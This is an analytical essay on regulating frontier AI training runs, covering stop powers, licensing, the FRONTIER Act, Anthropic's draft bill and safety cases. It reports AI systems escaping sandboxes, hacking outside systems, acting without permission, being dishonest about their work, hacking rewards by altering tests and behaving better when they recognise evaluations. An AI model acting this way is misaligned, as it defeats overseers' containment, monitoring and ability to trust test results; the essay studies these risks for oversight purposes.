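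Supporters of licensing point out that no company could pay for a catastrophe. Developers can also lobby to pay less. In April 2026, OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill that would shield frontier developers from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for causing more than $1 billion of property damage (Fortune, 2026). The bill, which Anthropic opposed, would protect them even when AI helped someone make a nuclear or biological weapon. Weil and colleagues call such limits on liability a risky bet while nobody knows how large the risks are or how to reduce them reliably. Anyone who would rely on lawsuits instead of permits therefore has to persuade legislatures not to limit developers' liability.

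### Regulating companies instead of models

An inspector needs to know what to inspect. Most of the licensing designs start from a model's training computation, which Ball and Ramakrishnan think is a mistake. In September 2024, the governor of California vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The same month, OpenAI released o1, whose gains came from reinforcement learning and from using more computation to reason before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

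Lawmakers would also have to decide which computation counts. Suppose a developer uses a model above the threshold to find a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a successor below the threshold. The law could cover the successor because of where its design came from, or exempt it because of its size. Ball and Ramakrishnan claim that each such question has many possible answers and that training methods change quickly, not that the questions are unanswerable.

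They would apply the law to companies instead, for instance those that spend more than a certain amount a year on AI research or computing. They counted five to ten frontier developers in the United States. Rules for a whole company can cover dangers that aren't tied to a particular model, such as the theft of research secrets or an employee sabotaging the safety systems.

This is not in itself an argument against licences, since a government could license companies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say that their approach fits strict requirements as well as light ones. But it suits inspection especially well. Someone working inside a company can follow whatever its researchers are doing without first settling which computations make up a run. The weak point is a small company that finds a cheap way to train a dangerous model, because it would spend too little for the law to notice. (Ball later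 worked in the White House and then joined OpenAI, but he wrote the paper before either job.)

### What the enacted laws allow

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is the model for most American law on the subject. Ziosi and colleagues say that it inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Shortly before it passed, The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported that the bill would require large developers to publish safety policies and report incidents within 15 days, with fines for violations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states and countries still disagree about key definitions and whom the rules should cover.

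| Law | Trigger | Stage covered | Who decides whether to go ahead | What officials can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties for companies above $500 million in yearly revenue | Mainly internal use and release | The developer | Nothing in advance; the state can seek fines |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | The developer | Nothing in advance; the state can seek fines |
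| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, under a similar framework | Broadly similar | The developer | Apparently nothing in advance |
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP | Mainly release and afterwards, though the developer may have to notify during training | The developer, until the European Commission intervenes | Access to the European market |

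New York nearly went further. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred some dangerous releases (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but the final version dropped that ban. Even under the ban, the developer would have judged its own model first.

The EU comes closest to having the power to stop AI development. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself, demand safeguards, and restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the market. But the Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could therefore keep a Californian company's model off the European market while the company went on training its next one.

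### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, would cover training itself. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, and the House sent it to committee the same day. It will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a federal override of state AI laws. Trahan said that Mythos's ability to carry out cyberattacks had helped persuade her, according to LawAI.

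The bill comes close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's design, because most of a company's duties depend on its size. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report on its abilities and risks when they deploy it. A company must also publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits if, over three years, it takes in more than $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must hire an outside evaluator licensed by the government and give that evaluator access to unredacted records at any time. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

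The Secretary can then suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, in four steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem unless there is no time. The order lasts at most 45 days.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
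3. To keep the suspension going, the Secretary makes a written finding and issues a final order. This lasts 90 days, and renewing it takes a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order normally stays in force meanwhile.

Unless the order says otherwise, it also covers modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not evade the order by altering the model slightly. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

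The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Such a risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". Under a literal reading, only the risk has to be present, and the disaster itself could be a year away. A court might read the definition more narrowly, because the literal reading leaves the word "imminent" adding very little.

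The bill also has gaps. Officials can raise the 10²⁶ threshold but can't lower it as algorithms improve. Only the very largest companies need a permanent evaluator, so the Secretary might not hear about a danger at a smaller developer in time to suspend its run.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft is broadly similar but includes a much weaker power to stop a model. The Department of Commerce could not halt a model itself and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The judge could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would have to report such a risk to the department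 within 72 hours of completing their assessment. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that no AI incident disclosed so far has done that much harm. The department would therefore always have to base its case on a forecast.

The draft bill has nearly the same size limits as the FRONTIER Act but a different procedure. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whose comments appear in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, complains that the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model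 alone. He says the department would also have to explain why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe.

Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. He nevertheless called the draft "pretty reasonable" overall, while Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the case for regulating companies, called it "astonishingly bad". Bullock suggested that the draft's stop power was kept weak because a president who disliked a particular company could abuse a strong one.

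The draft would also stop states and their courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that halting a dangerous model might become harder than it is now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has promised to revise the parts that override state law. He defends the role of the courts because a power to halt models needs protection against abuse, but he accepts that the bar cannot be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces his statement and rejects most of it. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

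### A run that might be dangerous

Imagine that a third company, Cedar, is halfway through a reinforcement learning run. In 3 of 1,000 practice tasks, the model has found a way to send data out of its sandbox. Half the evaluators think this was a software fault, which Cedar has now fixed, and put the chance of a disaster at one in 100,000. The others think the model is learning to evade control, and see a 2 per cent chance that it will carry out a cyberattack costing $50 billion. Stopping for 45 days would cost Cedar $300 million.

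The expected damage is 0.02 × $50 billion, or $1 billion, on the higher estimate, more than three times the cost of stopping, but only $500,000 on the lower one. Whether a pause is worthwhile therefore depends on which evaluators are right, and nobody can yet tell.

Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluators might never report anything, because the 72 hours begin only when they complete an assessment, and half of them see no imminent risk. The department could still go to court, and a $50 billion cyberattack would easily meet the requirements for size and type of harm. But Cedar would say that nothing has happened yet and that half the experts expect nothing to happen. It would offer closer monitoring as an alternative and point to its $300 million. A judge who gave no special weight to the department's view would probably let the run continue.

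The judge might not be able to stop Cedar from developing the model. CNA describes a power to block a model's "release or use", but Calvin describes one that also covers development. If CNA's wording is exact, the department would have to wait until Cedar wanted to use the model. The department's case would be far stronger if the model attacked somebody's computers, but by then the harm would have begun.

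A run intended to automate AI research could be even harder to stop. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's policy framework from June treated AI-accelerated AI development as a catastrophic risk in its own right. Hashim says the draft deals with the subject elsewhere, but the reported grounds for a halt do not include it, so the department would have to show that the research was about to lead to a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a loss of control.

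Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could probably stop Cedar for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination and use the time to investigate. If the evaluators were still divided at the end, a well-explained final order might survive in court, because judges tend to uphold an agency's reasoned choice between competing experts. But the Act does not require the Secretary to issue an order. A Secretary who believed the less worried evaluators, or who did not want to upset Cedar, could let the run continue.

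### Eighteen days in June

The US government has already stopped two frontier models without either law. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic cut off access to two of its most advanced models, including Fable 5, because the government had placed them under export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to The News International.

Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology out of the wrong foreign hands. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts agency decisions made under it from the usual rules on public participation and court review. It does not require officials to publish a finding that a model is dangerous, or to say what would end a suspension. The Center for American Progress wants any future restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts, and perhaps a way for Congress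 to override it.

The lack of published reasons was especially awkward because, as CNA notes, the administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. The officials may have had an excellent case, or they may have been punishing a company they disliked, and outsiders had no good way to check. The episode shows that the government can stop a model quickly, but it doesn't show that export controls could stop training, since Anthropic lost only the ability to offer finished models. Mowshowitz thinks the episode permanently damaged relations with allies and the reputation of American technology, but he still wants officials to be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards, under a formal procedure.

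The FRONTIER Act would have made officials give reasons early, but it would not have protected Anthropic from a short suspension made in error. If the Secretary had served a provisional order on 12 June and Anthropic had asked for a hearing the next day, Congress would have received the order and its preliminary basis by 15 June. But the Secretary's decision after the hearing would not have been due until 13 July, nearly two weeks after the real suspension ended, and no court could have reviewed the order before then except on constitutional grounds.

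Both bills try to stop officials from bypassing the new procedure. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president who gave some other reason might not be bound by that clause. Anthropic's draft would bar every department except Commerce from suspending a model, but Cimino says the draft leaves export controls in place. Commerce runs most of those controls, so if he is right, the department could use them again to avoid the judge.

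### The reply from supporters of licensing

Supporters of licensing object that a stop power places the burden of proof on the public. If officials are unsure about Cedar, the run continues, whereas an unsure licensing body could have kept it from starting. Cedar also holds most of the evidence. Mowshowitz points out that under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator chosen by the company would probably be the government's only source of information from inside it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, insists that government must approve any private evaluators and keep the power to act when they fail. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues for compulsory vetting before a model's release, and notes that the United States has long required this of other products that affect health and safety.

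Inspection also takes time, during which a dangerous model could do harm. Suppose evaluators test a model every two weeks and a dangerous ability appears at a random moment, on average a week before the next test. If the evaluators then need a week to interpret the results and three days to report them, and the department and the judge take a week each, the model runs for about 31 days before anyone halts it. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would save perhaps ten of those days. A licence with hold points would save more, but only if the ability appeared shortly before a pause.

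Supporters of stop powers could answer that a warning should shift the burden of proof to the developer. The law could list certain events, such as a model reaching outside its sandbox, that automatically pause a run until the developer shows that it is safe to resume. Cedar would then have had to stop at the first breach, whatever its evaluators thought, and prove that the fault was harmless. This works only for warnings that lawmakers have thought of, and it gives developers a reason not to look for them, so inspectors would have to run some of the tests themselves. Once a run is paused, the developer also needs permission to resume, which puts it in much the same position as a developer under a licensing system.

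## What a safety case can show before training

A developer that needs permission to start or resume a training run has to persuade an authority that the run is safe enough. The authority can approve the run on its merits only if a safety case can show this before the model is finished.

Anthropic, which published sketches of safety cases in 2024, thinks it is probably infeasible to guarantee mathematically that an AI system will be safe in the real world. Ideally, a safety case would set an upper limit on the probability that training or deploying the system causes a catastrophe, and support that limit with an argument others can check. A full case could easily be hundreds of pages long, but a miniature one is enough to show where the difficulties are.

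### A miniature safety case

Dogwood, another hypothetical company, has a pretrained model and wants to put it through a large reinforcement learning run. It claims that the first tenth of the run, up to a hold point, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing 1,000 or more deaths. This is a much looser target than the 1 in 10 million a year that Buhl and colleagues use as an illustration. The claim covers only training on Dogwood's own computers, with the security the case describes, not any later use of the model.

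Dogwood's argument needs all of these claims to be true:

| Claim | Evidence available before the run | What only the run can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Dogwood has thought of every serious way in which the run could cause a catastrophe. | Reviews by outside experts, reports of past incidents | Dangers that nobody foresaw |
| Until the hold point, the model's abilities will stay below a stated ceiling. | Tests of the pretrained model, results of smaller runs | The new model's abilities |
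| The sandbox and the monitors would stop any model below that ceiling from doing serious harm. | Attempts by staff and existing models to break out, drills | Whether they stop the new model |
| Training will not teach the model to hide its actions from the monitors. | Checks of the training tasks and their grading, behaviour of earlier models | What the model has learned |
| Nobody can steal the model. | Security audits, practice break-ins | Very little |

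If one of these claims is false, the argument fails, though the run may still be harmless. Dogwood can more or less settle only the claim about theft before the run starts. Its evidence for the others comes from people's foresight and from existing models, so it has to assume that the new model will not be too different from those models. The hold point makes this assumption safer, because a model usually changes less in a tenth of a run than in the whole run.

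Smaller training runs can provide evidence about a larger one because they produce models that researchers can examine. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In August, it kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs and tests to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". The findings from smaller runs apply to the large run only if nothing important changes in between, and some abilities may appear within a threefold increase in computation.

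The claim about containment can fail even after a developer has worked hard on containment. After July, OpenAI restructured its research systems to keep models off the live internet, but on 20 September an agent reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report. A reviewer who examined the containment on 19 September might well have found good evidence that it worked.

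A safety case for pretraining would depend even more on the claim about ability. A model in pretraining does not use tools, so it has few ways to do harm until somebody uses it. But at the start Dogwood would have no version of the model to test, so it could only extrapolate from older and smaller models.

### Inability, safeguards and trust

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides arguments for safety into four categories. A developer can argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. Dogwood's case combines the first three.

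The simplest argument for a finished model is an *inability argument*. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, experts decide which abilities would be dangerous, and tests show that the model lacks them. The sketch includes a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and for further training with roughly a tenth as much computation as pretraining. If changes go beyond that margin, the developer has to write a new case. A pretraining run several times larger than the last one would exceed the margin early on, so the old tests would no longer support the argument.

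Inability arguments also stop working once models become dangerous. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI determined on 7 August that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. After that, OpenAI could hardly argue that Astra was unable to carry out a serious attack. Dogwood claims only that its model will stay below a ceiling, but it still needs a measure of ability that an outside authority can check. OpenAI's proposed measure, perplexity, does not yet meet this need because, according to InfoCom, the values OpenAI has published come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

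In a *safeguards argument*, the developer accepts that the model may be dangerous but argues that people and machines would stop it. The developer can partly test this before a run by having existing models attack the sandbox, as OpenAI does with its strongest models. The argument also depends on speed. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. It expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation was a false alarm. OpenAI has since built a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to ITHome. But if each step takes the full time allowed, the model could work for about an hour before anyone gives that order, so the safety case would have to show that it could do nothing catastrophic in that time.

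A *trustworthiness argument* is the hardest to make in advance. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, began assessing OpenAI's models in November. It is examining four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
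- The models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These are sensible things to check, but researchers can check most of them only after a model is trained, and one only after staff have used it. Before a training run, Dogwood could at most predict that its new model would pass.

Such predictions can be wrong even when the previous model behaved fairly well. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the newer model had become worse in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI caught the problem in testing before release, but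 only after training the model.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to need AI advisers once AI systems are much more powerful, presumably because people will no longer be able to assess those systems unaided. An authority would then need a safety case for the adviser too. The other arguments may also come to depend on trusting AI, because OpenAI expects models to do most security work before long, including defence against other models. OpenAI could then rely on its safeguards only as far as it had reason to trust the models that operate them.

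### What OpenAI asks of its own training runs

On 28 September 2026, eight days after the containment failure, OpenAI published guidelines that call for safety documents before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and is still working on a framework to codify the practices. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or public deployment. They also would not have applied to the pretraining run that Anthropic postponed, because they concern only reinforcement learning.

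According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report by 卜, the documents must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The alignment section must address *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. For example, a model asked to write a working program might alter the tests that check the program. OpenAI wants people and AI agents to look for training tasks with such loopholes, and wants the grading to penalise models that exploit them. It also wants to stop automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model that lost marks for admitting to a bad plan might learn to keep the plan and leave out the admission.

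For containment, OpenAI recommends repeatedly attacking the sandbox with versions of the model saved during training. This partly fills a gap in a case like Dogwood's, because a recent version of the new model tests the sandbox better than an older model does. Developers should also store records of what their agents do in a form that nobody can alter. Monitors should catch as much misbehaviour as possible, and a run should pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

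Once the documents are ready, a colleague writes a dissent report identifying weaknesses in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is supposed to carry out a plan to pause every affected run.

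These requirements are substantial, though OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them. The leaders who approve a run all work for OpenAI, and they could all approve one without having agreed how much danger they were accepting, because the requirements do not appear to set a maximum acceptable risk.

thezvi calls the guidelines a good aspirational list but does not think that meeting all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries that they work by listing dangers, which leaves out whatever nobody has thought to list. He also wants OpenAI to treat an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. This would help with the evidence as well, because attempts are probably much more common than successes and show earlier that a model has learned something bad.

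According to OpenAI's post of November 2026, the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, so the most important evidence at this stage is evidence that these work. OpenAI also measures *monitorability*, or how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it.

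At internal deployment, staff can let the model use more of the internet, the company's messages and its code, so evidence of alignment, controls on the systems around the model and live monitoring all matter more. This remains true at public release, when many more people gain access. The safety reviews between stages cover both the model and the safeguards. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

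The sequence makes sense because a developer can test a sandbox before the new model exists, but can't learn whether to trust the model until after. However, it makes training depend on containment that had failed two months earlier.

### How much confidence the evidence can give

Suppose Dogwood wants to know how often its pretrained model tries to break out of the sandbox. It sets the model *n* independent tasks and sees no attempts. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. As with the 30 million years of operation without a disaster, setting this chance to 0.05 gives the upper limit on *p* at 95 per cent confidence, about 3/*n*.

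After 300 tasks without an attempt, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, Dogwood would need about 30,000 tasks without a single attempt. If it saw one attempt, it would need about 47,000 tasks in all. Developers can run this many tests because the tests are automated. But a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still allow 1,000 attempts in a training run of 10 million tasks, so Dogwood would also need good containment.

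The tasks also have to be *representative*, meaning that they resemble what the model will encounter in training and that the model behaves in them as it would there. This is difficult during a training run because the model keeps changing. A result from the start of the run gives much less assurance about the version a week later. Since Dogwood cannot run trials of a catastrophe, it has to count lesser events, such as attempts to break out, and infer the risk of catastrophe from those.

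Combining claims lowers confidence further. Suppose Dogwood is 95 per cent sure of each of its five claims, and the claims are independent. It can then be only about 77 per cent sure (0.95⁵) that all five are true. To be 95 per cent sure of all five, it would need to be about 99 per cent sure of each. If the claims are not independent, the overall figure could be anywhere from 75 per cent, if no two can be false at once, to 95 per cent, if they are always true or false together.

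The remaining 23 per cent is the chance that at least one claim is false, not the chance of a catastrophe. If a claim is false, the safety case no longer establishes any limit on the danger.

OpenAI arranges its protections in layers so that one can fail without causing harm. If each of three independent layers fails 5 per cent of the time, all three fail together 1 time in 8,000 (0.05³). But the layers may share a weakness. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the new model is clever enough to get past all of them, the chance of total failure is at least 1 per cent, and adding layers with the same weakness will not bring it below that. An authority should therefore ask how good each protection is and what could make several fail at once.

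Another difficulty is that the argument itself may be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examine this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When an argument concludes that a disaster is extremely unlikely, its conclusion holds only if the argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

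Suppose Dogwood estimates in its safety case that the risk of catastrophe is one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance that the safety case contains a serious flaw, and that the risk is 1 per cent if it does. The total risk is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times Dogwood's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. If Dogwood refined its calculation until it showed a risk of one in a billion, the total would hardly change.

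Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg applied this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared that its collisions might create tiny black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays (fast particles from space) had been causing similar collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years without harm. This argument had a gap, because a black hole created by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, whereas one created by the collider might move slowly enough to stay. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore added an argument about white dwarfs and neutron stars. These are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes, yet astronomers can see that they survive for a very long time.

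Ord and his co-authors thought the collider's safety arguments were thorough but not infallible. They argued that nobody could be confident the risk was as low as one in a billion if the reasoning behind that estimate was much more likely than that to contain a mistake. They did not claim that the collider was dangerous.

Dogwood's position is worse than the physicists' in two ways. Something close to the physicists' experiment had already happened in nature a vast number of times, but there is no natural record of frontier training. And even if the physicists' argument had failed, there would have been little reason to expect a disaster, whereas many AI researchers see a serious danger unless developers find a way to prevent it. If a flaw in Dogwood's case meant a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the total risk would rise to about 1 in 1,000.

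Independent reviewers can lower the total in the formula by making an undetected flaw less likely, and safeguards that don't depend on the main argument can lower it by reducing the danger if there is a flaw. But Dogwood would need an extraordinary amount of either to meet Buhl and colleagues' illustrative target. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent when the argument is flawed, Dogwood would have to be 99.999 per cent sure that its argument was sound.

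### When a model recognises a test

All of these figures assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. But a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. It may have learned in training to behave better in certain situations, without any intent to deceive.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which means that if it saw one example of each, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. The study shows that models could often recognise tests, but not that they behaved differently as a result.

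A study by Apollo Research and OpenAI provides evidence that they do. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained models not to take covert actions, such as breaking rules and hiding it. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often reasoned that they were being tested. When the researchers varied this awareness, models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of the test than when they were not. The researchers could not rule out that greater awareness accounted for some of the improvement. Both studies used models from 2025, and more capable models are likely to be at least as good at recognising tests.

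A large number of trials can provide much less evidence if the model recognises some of them as tests. Suppose Dogwood's model passes all 30,000 tasks but recognises nine out of ten of them as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 3,000 tasks provide evidence of how it behaves when it does not recognise a test. They support a limit of about 1 in 1,000, not 1 in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials can provide this evidence.

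This also weakens the evidence available at a hold point, because the model may have become better at recognising tests during the run. OpenAI's guidelines say that developers should track test recognition and set the levels at which a run must be blocked, according to The Indian Express. Such a limit works only if researchers can detect the recognition, which is easy when the model writes "this looks like a test" but much harder when it does not. Researchers are trying to detect unstated recognition by examining the model's internal workings. Goodfire, another of the organisations assessing OpenAI's models, specialises in this kind of analysis.

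### Objections from safety engineers

British nuclear regulators introduced safety cases formally in 1965, and other industries adopted them later. There is little empirical evidence that they work, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, though most people who use them think they do. Feakins and colleagues, who come from this tradition, do not think AI researchers have copied it properly.

Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that most AI safety cases assess whether a finished model is safe to deploy, whereas an engineering safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. The makers of an aircraft engine reduce the danger at every step, and tests are only part of their evidence that it is safe. AI developers tend to argue that a model is safe because they looked for problems and did not find any. Feakins and colleagues want the case to cover earlier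 choices too, such as whether to train the model in a way that makes its reasoning harder to read.

This supports requiring a safety case before training, but it also counts against dividing the work by stage, as OpenAI does with guidelines that cover only reinforcement learning. Feakins and colleagues make the same complaint about a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the dangers at the next. Dogwood's case has the same fault because it takes the pretrained model as given, although what the model learned in pretraining may affect whether it later hides its actions.

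Feakins and colleagues also find mistakes in how AI researchers construct their arguments. One published template offers test results as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. Failing a set of hacking tests shows only that the model could not do those tasks on that day with those tools. To conclude that it poses no risk, a developer would also have to argue that the tasks cover the dangerous abilities and that nobody could get better results from the same model.

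Safety cases can also turn into what engineers call "paper safety", where people produce a document to confirm a decision they have already made. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, is a notorious example. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing safety cases makes people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a good safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

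Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers should also read a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous. OpenAI's dissent report is similar. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety authorities, including the UK Ministry of Defence, have considered risk cases and rejected them. But Feakins and colleagues also say that engineers designed risk cases to replace safety cases, so the rejection is only weak evidence against using the two together. The dissent report is also a sensible protection against paper safety, provided its writer can disagree with senior colleagues without suffering for it.

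Defenders of safety cases can accept much of this criticism. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be adequate, even for models in the near future. They argue that writing out the argument helps developers and reviewers find its weaknesses by making implicit assumptions explicit. If Dogwood gave an authority only its sandbox results, the authority might not notice that they concern an older model. In the safety case, Dogwood states that the results hold only below a certain level of ability. The authority can then ask how Dogwood chose that level, who will measure it and what happens if the model exceeds it.

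An incomplete safety case can also be enough to justify a refusal. Dogwood would need about 30,000 representative trials without a failure to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the rate of breakout attempts, but one confirmed escape would refute its claim that the sandbox holds. Before a run at a new scale, no developer can yet show that the risk is extremely small, but an authority may well have enough evidence to conclude that a particular run is not ready.

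## Deciding when the evidence is inconclusive and experts disagree

Suppose Dogwood now applies for permission to do its full reinforcement learning run. The reviewers find no fatal flaw in its safety case, but they do not accept that it proves the risk is as low as Dogwood claims. The authority must still decide whether to approve the run.

| What the authority can do | The mistake it risks |
|---|---|
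| Refuse | Stopping a run that would have been harmless and useful |
| Approve | Permitting a run that ends in disaster |
| Approve a smaller step | Causing the disaster during that step, or reading too much into a step that went well |
| Wait for more evidence | Losing benefits in the meantime and learning nothing |

Delaying approval is better than refusing it only if someone uses the time to learn more about the risks. A fixed delay, such as Amodei's 60 to 90 days, does not ensure that this happens.

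### A threshold for approval

The simplest rule compares the average gain with the average loss. Let B be the benefit if the run goes well, L the loss if it ends in disaster, and p the probability that approval leads to disaster. If refusing counts as zero, approving is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average. This is positive only if

p < B / (B + L)

Only the ratio of L to B matters, so if the authority thinks a disaster would be 100 times as bad as a successful run would be good, it can set B = 1 and L = 100. The threshold is then 1/101, or about 1 per cent. It rises to about 9 per cent if the ratio is 10 and falls to about 0.1 per cent if the ratio is 1,000.

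The authority needs a value for p to apply the rule, so it asks two experts. One accepts Dogwood's argument and estimates 0.01 per cent. The other expects the containment to fail and estimates 10 per cent. The arithmetic mean is about 5 per cent, well over the threshold, so the authority refuses.

The authority could instead take the geometric mean of the experts' odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so 10 per cent is 1 to 9 and 0.01 per cent is 1 to 9,999. The geometric mean is the square root of their product, which gives odds of about 1 to 300, or about 0.33 per cent. That is under the threshold, so the authority would grant the licence. The experts' estimates are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on how the authority combines them.

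### Which average to use

Supporters of the geometric mean complain that the arithmetic mean barely reflects how low the optimist's estimate is. If she said 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, only the geometric mean would change much, falling to about 0.03 per cent.

Random mistakes also distort an arithmetic mean when the true figure is close to zero, because an estimate has much more room to be too high than too low. Suppose ten reviewers all believe the risk is 0.1 per cent, but one misplaces a decimal point and writes 10 per cent. The arithmetic mean jumps to 1.09 per cent, and Dogwood loses its licence. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), Jonathan Baron and colleagues explain that such errors push an average towards 50 per cent. The median avoids this problem, and arguably so does the geometric mean of the odds.

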